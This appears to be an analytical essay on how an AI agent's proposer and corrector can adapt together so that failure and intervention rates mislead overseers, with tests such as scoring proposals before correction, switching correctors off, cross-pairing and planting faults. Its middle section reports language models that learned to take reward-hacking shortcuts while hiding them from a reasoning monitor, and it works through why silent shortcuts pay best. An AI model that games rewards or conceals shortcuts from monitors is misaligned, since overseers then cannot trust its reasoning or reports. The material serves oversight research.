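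The plaintiffs' lawyer accepted that the driver, McGee, had been negligent, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*. But he argued that Tesla was also at fault because Autopilot did not switch off when drivers showed signs of distraction, and because Tesla let drivers use it on smaller roads it had not designed the system for. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault (Insurance Journal, 2025).

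In August 2025, the jury assigned 33 per cent of the responsibility to Tesla and 67 per cent to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. CBT News reports that the award against Tesla was 42.6 million dollars in compensation and 200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed briefs supporting the company. The Chamber objects that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry, and that the punitive damages are excessive.

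The percentages record how the jurors compared the two parties' fault, not how much each physically contributed to the crash. If the plaintiffs were right about Autopilot, either an attentive driver or a system that switched off in time could have prevented the crash. The driver's inattention and the system's failure to switch off would then both be but-for causes, and Shapley values with perfect conduct as the baseline would split the responsibility equally. The jury's unequal split must therefore reflect something else, such as how far each party fell short of its duty.

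The 33 per cent figure also does not mean that Autopilot causes a third of such crashes, or that there was a one-in-three chance that it caused this one. It does not measure how safe drivers are with Autopilot compared with driving unaided. Nor does it explain most of the award, over 80 per cent of which is punitive damages. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the court told jurors to base those damages on how much Tesla knew about the danger, how serious its misconduct was and how much it could afford to pay.

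The jury's division of fault is also a poor guide to what to fix. The jury assigned McGee twice as much fault as Tesla, but changing the software could affect every driver who becomes distracted, while correcting McGee's behaviour would affect only him.

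## How adaptation hides faults from overseers, and how to test for it

People who oversee an agent in daily use usually see two figures, the agent's failure rate and the corrector's intervention rate. Either can improve while the agent develops a serious weakness. In the running example, the agent failed 20 times and the corrector intervened 80 times in every 1,000 steps. As before, the corrector fixes every error it detects and never changes a correct proposal.

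### Two misleading improvements

Suppose both components keep training on the joint result and the proposer becomes careless. Its error rate rises to 30 per cent, while the corrector improves with practice and misses only 5 per cent of errors. In 1,000 steps, the proposer makes 300 errors and 15 get through. The failure rate falls from 2 to 1.5 per cent, so anyone who tracks failures sees an improvement. But without the corrector, the agent would now fail on 30 per cent of steps, up from 10.

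Now suppose instead that the proposer improves unevenly. Its error rate falls to 4 per cent, but most of the remaining errors are in the corrector's blind spot, so the corrector misses 60 per cent of them. Of 40 errors in 1,000 steps, it catches 16 and misses 24. Interventions fall from 8 to 1.6 per cent of steps, so the proposer seems to need little supervision, yet failures rise to 2.4 per cent.

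| | Original agent | Careless proposer | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Interventions | 8% | 28.5% | 1.6% |
| Errors before correction | 10% | 30% | 4% |
| Share of errors the corrector misses | 20% | 5% | 60% |

The blind spot can matter more even if the corrector hasn't changed. Suppose the corrector always catches ordinary errors but misses 80 per cent of hard ones. If the original proposer made 75 ordinary errors and 25 hard ones, the corrector missed 20 of the 100. If the new proposer makes 10 ordinary errors and 30 hard ones, it misses 24 of the 40. Training that penalises interventions could cause this shift, because it discourages only the errors that the corrector detects. A human corrector might also become complacent with so little to correct.

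Overseers would also be able to detect the reassuring drop in interventions before the rise in failures. In 1,000 steps, a drop from 80 interventions to 16 is unmistakable, but a rise from 20 failures to 24 could easily be chance. Overseers would need about 21,000 steps before the change and another 21,000 after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise.

Under these assumptions, overseers could find both problems by combining the two figures. Failures and interventions add up to the proposer's error rate, and the failures' share of that total is the corrector's miss rate. But real correctors also change correct proposals. A careless proposer with a good corrector gives 1.5 per cent failures and 28.5 per cent interventions, but so does the original proposer with a corrector that catches 85 of the proposer's 100 errors and harmlessly changes 200 correct proposals. Some failures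 also go unnoticed, such as a wrong database entry that nobody reads for months.

### A better driver in a less safe car

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, found a blind spot of this kind in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor used laser measurements to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training and tested each version with the same monitor in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips with different traffic and random variations.

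The table compares the second version of the network with the fifth, which was the last. The middle column shows the monitor's *coverage*, the share of crashes it prevented.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
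| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The last version drove more safely in all four conditions, but with the monitor on, the car crashed slightly more often. Further training had mostly removed the mistakes that the monitor could handle. The monitor played no part in that training, so the network had not learned to evade it. A blind spot can therefore become more important without either component adapting to the other.

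The result undermines a common shortcut in safety assessment, which is to measure a monitor's coverage once and then multiply the share of crashes it misses by the crash rate of each new driving network. With coverage measured on the second version, this calculation predicts 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the last version, 39 per cent below the actual figure of 0.174.

The simulated car was very immature. Without the monitor, even the last version crashed every two or three kilometres. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the problem can occur and don't conclude how common it is.

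### When the corrector's signal becomes part of training

Developers with a good fault detector are often tempted to train against it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google did so by accident. The company meant to penalise a language model for *reward hacking*, or taking shortcuts that score well without doing the task properly. But the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, where the model might openly discuss a shortcut.

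Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the training run, while features of its solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

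Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. If shortcuts increased by 26 per cent, as these features did, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones would have risen from about 11 to about 46.

This small run did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as training continued.

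Such a penalty can fail. Suppose that passing a task earns 1 point, a shortcut always passes, and an honest attempt passes 40 per cent of the time. Mentioning a shortcut in the reasoning loses 0.5 points. An honest attempt then earns 0.4 points on average, a shortcut mentioned in the reasoning earns 0.5, and an unmentioned shortcut earns 1. Raising the penalty to 0.8 makes a mentioned shortcut worse than an honest attempt, but an unmentioned shortcut still earns the most.

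The control tasks were different because the penalty depended on the proposed action. If a filter correctly identifies too much throttle, a controller can avoid the penalty only by proposing less throttle. This may be why Hamilton and colleagues found that agents penalised for interventions often docked more reliably without their filter. By contrast, written reasoning is evidence about the action, and training can change that reasoning without changing the action.

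The difference is partly one of degree, since a filter may also measure the danger incompletely. A penalty for interventions then discourages only the errors that the filter detects, as in the blind-spot example. The penalty is safest when the corrector measures the harmful behaviour directly and catches nearly all of it.

One way to keep a monitor informative is to leave it out of training. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a researcher describes a reinforcement-learning stage that bases rewards only on outcomes, not on the reasoning, to avoid teaching the model to trick the grader. The researcher acknowledges that an earlier stage, which trained the model on examples, put some pressure on the reasoning.

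This precaution may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models learned to take shortcuts while describing a real solution in their reasoning. This happened when training included a KL penalty, which is commonly used to discourage a model from drifting far from its earlier behaviour. Overseers therefore need to check the solutions as well as the reasoning, as Google did when it compared the two.

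### Scoring proposals before correction

The most direct test is to record each proposal before the corrector sees it and have someone or something else judge it. This would reveal the careless proposer at once, because its error rate has tripled. Also recording which errors the corrector caught would reveal the blind spot, because it gives the corrector's miss rate.

Recording what an agent does takes much less work than judging its proposals. Chen and colleagues captured every language model request, response and tool use with a small program between the agent and the model, without changing the agent. A simulator can calculate whether a proposed steering command would cause a crash, but experts may need many minutes to decide whether a plan is sound, and they often disagree. Overseers can reduce this work by scoring a random sample, as long as it includes proposals that the corrector accepted.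 If they score only the proposals that the corrector changed, they will never find an error it missed.

The judge also has to differ from the corrector. If a developer uses the same language model for both, the judge will probably miss the errors that the corrector misses. In the blind-spot example, such a judge would find only the 16 errors that the corrector caught, and the developer would estimate the proposer's error rate at 1.6 per cent.

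Even a perfect judge sees only the situations that the corrected agent reaches. If a filter always slows a racing controller before a bend, the controller may propose sensible steering from then on. Without the filter, it would enter the bend too fast, and nobody would have scored its proposals at that speed.

### Switching the corrector off

Running the agent without its corrector covers those situations. Hamilton and colleagues ran their on-off test at intervals during training as well as at the end, to see when a gap appeared between the scores with and without the corrector. How much an agent depended on its corrector varied with the random seed, so each trained agent needs its own test.

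*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines a monitor's *safety gain* as how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it, and the *residual hazard* as the danger that remains compared with an ideal system. If we measure both in failures per 100 steps, the original corrector has a safety gain of 8 and leaves a residual hazard of 2.

A higher safety gain does not necessarily mean a better monitor. With the careless proposer, the gain rises to 28.5, but the improved corrector would have had a gain of only 9.5 with the original proposer, so most of the increase comes from the proposer's additional errors. In the blind-spot example, the gain falls to 1.6. An engineer could take this as good news because the proposer no longer depends much on its corrector, but it also means that the corrector now provides little protection.

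Errors also accumulate over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and any uncorrected error ruins it. With their correctors on, the original agent completes 67 per cent of tasks and the careless one 74 per cent. With the correctors off, those rates fall to 12 per cent and less than 0.1 per cent.

The test needs a simulator or an isolated copy of the environment because it deliberately lets the agent fail. It can therefore miss any danger the simulator leaves out. It also needs a comparison group that trained without the corrector, as in the docking tests.

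Repeating a run with the corrector on can also be misleading, because one needless brake might slow a car enough that it never reaches the hazard from the first run. Terrosi and colleagues therefore recorded each drive without the monitor, then replayed the same actions with the monitor running and its brakes enabled only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. This showed whether the monitor could have prevented that crash, but it left out any accidents caused by needless braking. Each replay also ended once the car had avoided the crash, so the method would miss delayed trouble like that of the simulated drones that crashed after a supervisor had returned control.

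### Changing partners and freezing parts

Components that learn together can develop habits that work only with each other. Two agents that learn a cooperative card game together might use a certain discard as a signal that another player wouldn't understand. In *cross-play*, researchers pair agents that did not train together. An engineer can likewise pair saved versions of a proposer and a corrector that did not train together.

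In the careless-proposer example, the original and new versions make four pairs. If the new corrector misses 5 per cent of any proposer's errors, the failure rates are:

| | Original corrector | New corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Original proposer | 2% | 0.5% |
| New proposer | 6% | 1.5% |

The two mixed pairs show how each component has changed. The new proposer fails three times as often as the original with either corrector, so it has become worse. The new corrector reduces failures with either proposer, so it has become better in general. If the corrector had learned only to recognise the new proposer's habits, it might still miss 20 per cent of the original proposer's errors, and the failure rate in the top right would be 2 per cent.

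Kushwaha and Biron made this kind of comparison when they tested one filter's safety margin with other flight policies, and the driving experiment paired one monitor with five versions of a network.

The number of pairs to test grows quickly, since five proposers and five correctors make 25 pairs. A poor score can also reflect a harmless mismatch, such as a planner that numbers a website's buttons from zero and an executor that starts from one. If all the partners learned from similar data, they may share a blind spot that makes a good score misleading.

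Freezing one component *during* training makes changes in the joint score easier to trace, as it did for the levels of a hierarchy. In the driving experiment, the monitor was fixed, so its drop in coverage clearly came from changes in the network. Freezing can also help locate a lazy agent like ReMA's executor. An engineer can pair the trained executor with the original planner and see whether the executor starts contributing again.

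Freezing a component keeps the two from responding to each other's latest changes, so an agent may behave well while its components train in turn, then drift once they learn together. People cannot be frozen, but a hospital or an airline can approximate the test by showing staff the same recorded cases at different times. However, staff may remember the cases or learn from the test.

### Planting known faults

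If natural errors are rare, overseers can plant some and count how many the corrector catches. Anthropic's test of whether programmers would refuse a dangerous command worked this way. The method gives a miss rate without waiting for real errors, but a planted fault must do no harm if the corrector approves it.

Airports have long used this method. *Threat image projection* adds stored X-ray images of weapons and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. The system records whether the screener notices the threat, then shows the screener the result. Many airports follow EU rules that require screeners with low scores to take further training and pass a test before they resume work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

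The scores are useful only if planted threats resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of these images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 24 per cent contained visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26 per cent showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems appeared in 34 per cent of the images. The share was 65 per cent when the system had added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8 per cent when it had added the threat to a bag.

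Screeners at this airport noticed 88 per cent of planted threats. If they caught every unrealistic one, they would have missed about 18 per cent of the realistic ones, compared with 12 per cent of all planted threats. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many of the unrealistic images they recognised as fake. Screeners' scores on planted threats do predict their results in covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

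Planting faults can also change how well the corrector works. Airport screeners miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, so one purpose of planted images is to make threats appear more often. This helps with complacency, but the hit rate measured with planted images may not hold if the airport stops using them.

The choice of faults matters as much as their realism. Suppose an engineer tests the corrector from the blind-spot example with faults based on the original proposer's errors, three ordinary ones for each hard one. The corrector still misses 20 per cent of these faults, so the engineer sees no problem. In use, however, the corrector now misses 60 per cent of the proposer's errors. The engineer could discover this by reporting the miss rate for each kind of error and scoring a sample of current proposals to find out how common each kind now is.

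Small samples also make test results unreliable. If a corrector misses 20 per cent of errors, a test with 100 planted faults could easily give a miss rate anywhere from 12 to 28 per cent. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining enough results for a proper statistical analysis and using a large set of threats that represents what screeners have to find.

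A test with planted faults measures the corrector's miss rate but not the proposer's error rate. If the error rate rose from 10 to 30 per cent while the miss rate fell from 20 to 5 per cent, the test would show only the fall in the miss rate.

### If the parts are never separated

One objection to most of these tests is that only joint performance matters if the components always work together. The agent with the careless proposer fails less often than the original, so its users are better off. Oh and colleagues' theorem supports this view when the filter is perfect and always on.

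The driving experiment also supports the objection. An engineer who tested each network alone would have chosen the last version, although the car was safer with the second. When engineers choose between complete agents for use under the same conditions, joint performance is the right measure, and a component's solo score can lead to the wrong choice.

How well the objection holds up depends on how often the components are separated. If the corrector is unavailable on a share $p$ of steps, the expected failure rates in per cent are

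$$\text{original: } 2(1-p) + 10p, \qquad \text{careless proposer: } 1.5(1-p) + 30p.$$

The agent with the careless proposer does better than the original if $p$, the share of steps on which the corrector is missing, is below about 2.4 per cent, and worse if it is above. The agent with the blind spot does better than the original only if $p$ is above 6.25 per cent.

This calculation treats all failures as equally serious and independent. But an outage may cause many failures in a row before anyone can respond. The corrector may also be least reliable in unusual conditions, when the proposer's output most needs correcting.

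Components are also separated when one of them is replaced, as when a developer changes the language model behind a planner or an airline hires new staff to supervise a system. The new pair has never worked together, so the old pair's joint record is no longer a reliable guide. Terrosi and colleagues therefore call for assessing the whole system whenever the learned component changes, although this takes much more work than testing the components separately.

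For very safe systems, joint performance may also be too hard to measure. If an agent must fail on fewer than one step in a million, engineers need about three million steps without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that it meets the standard, and they would have to start again after each update. Tests of the components can reveal a worsening proposer or a growing blind spot long before enough joint failures have occurred to measure, but they cannot replace tests of the whole agent, as the driving experiment showed.
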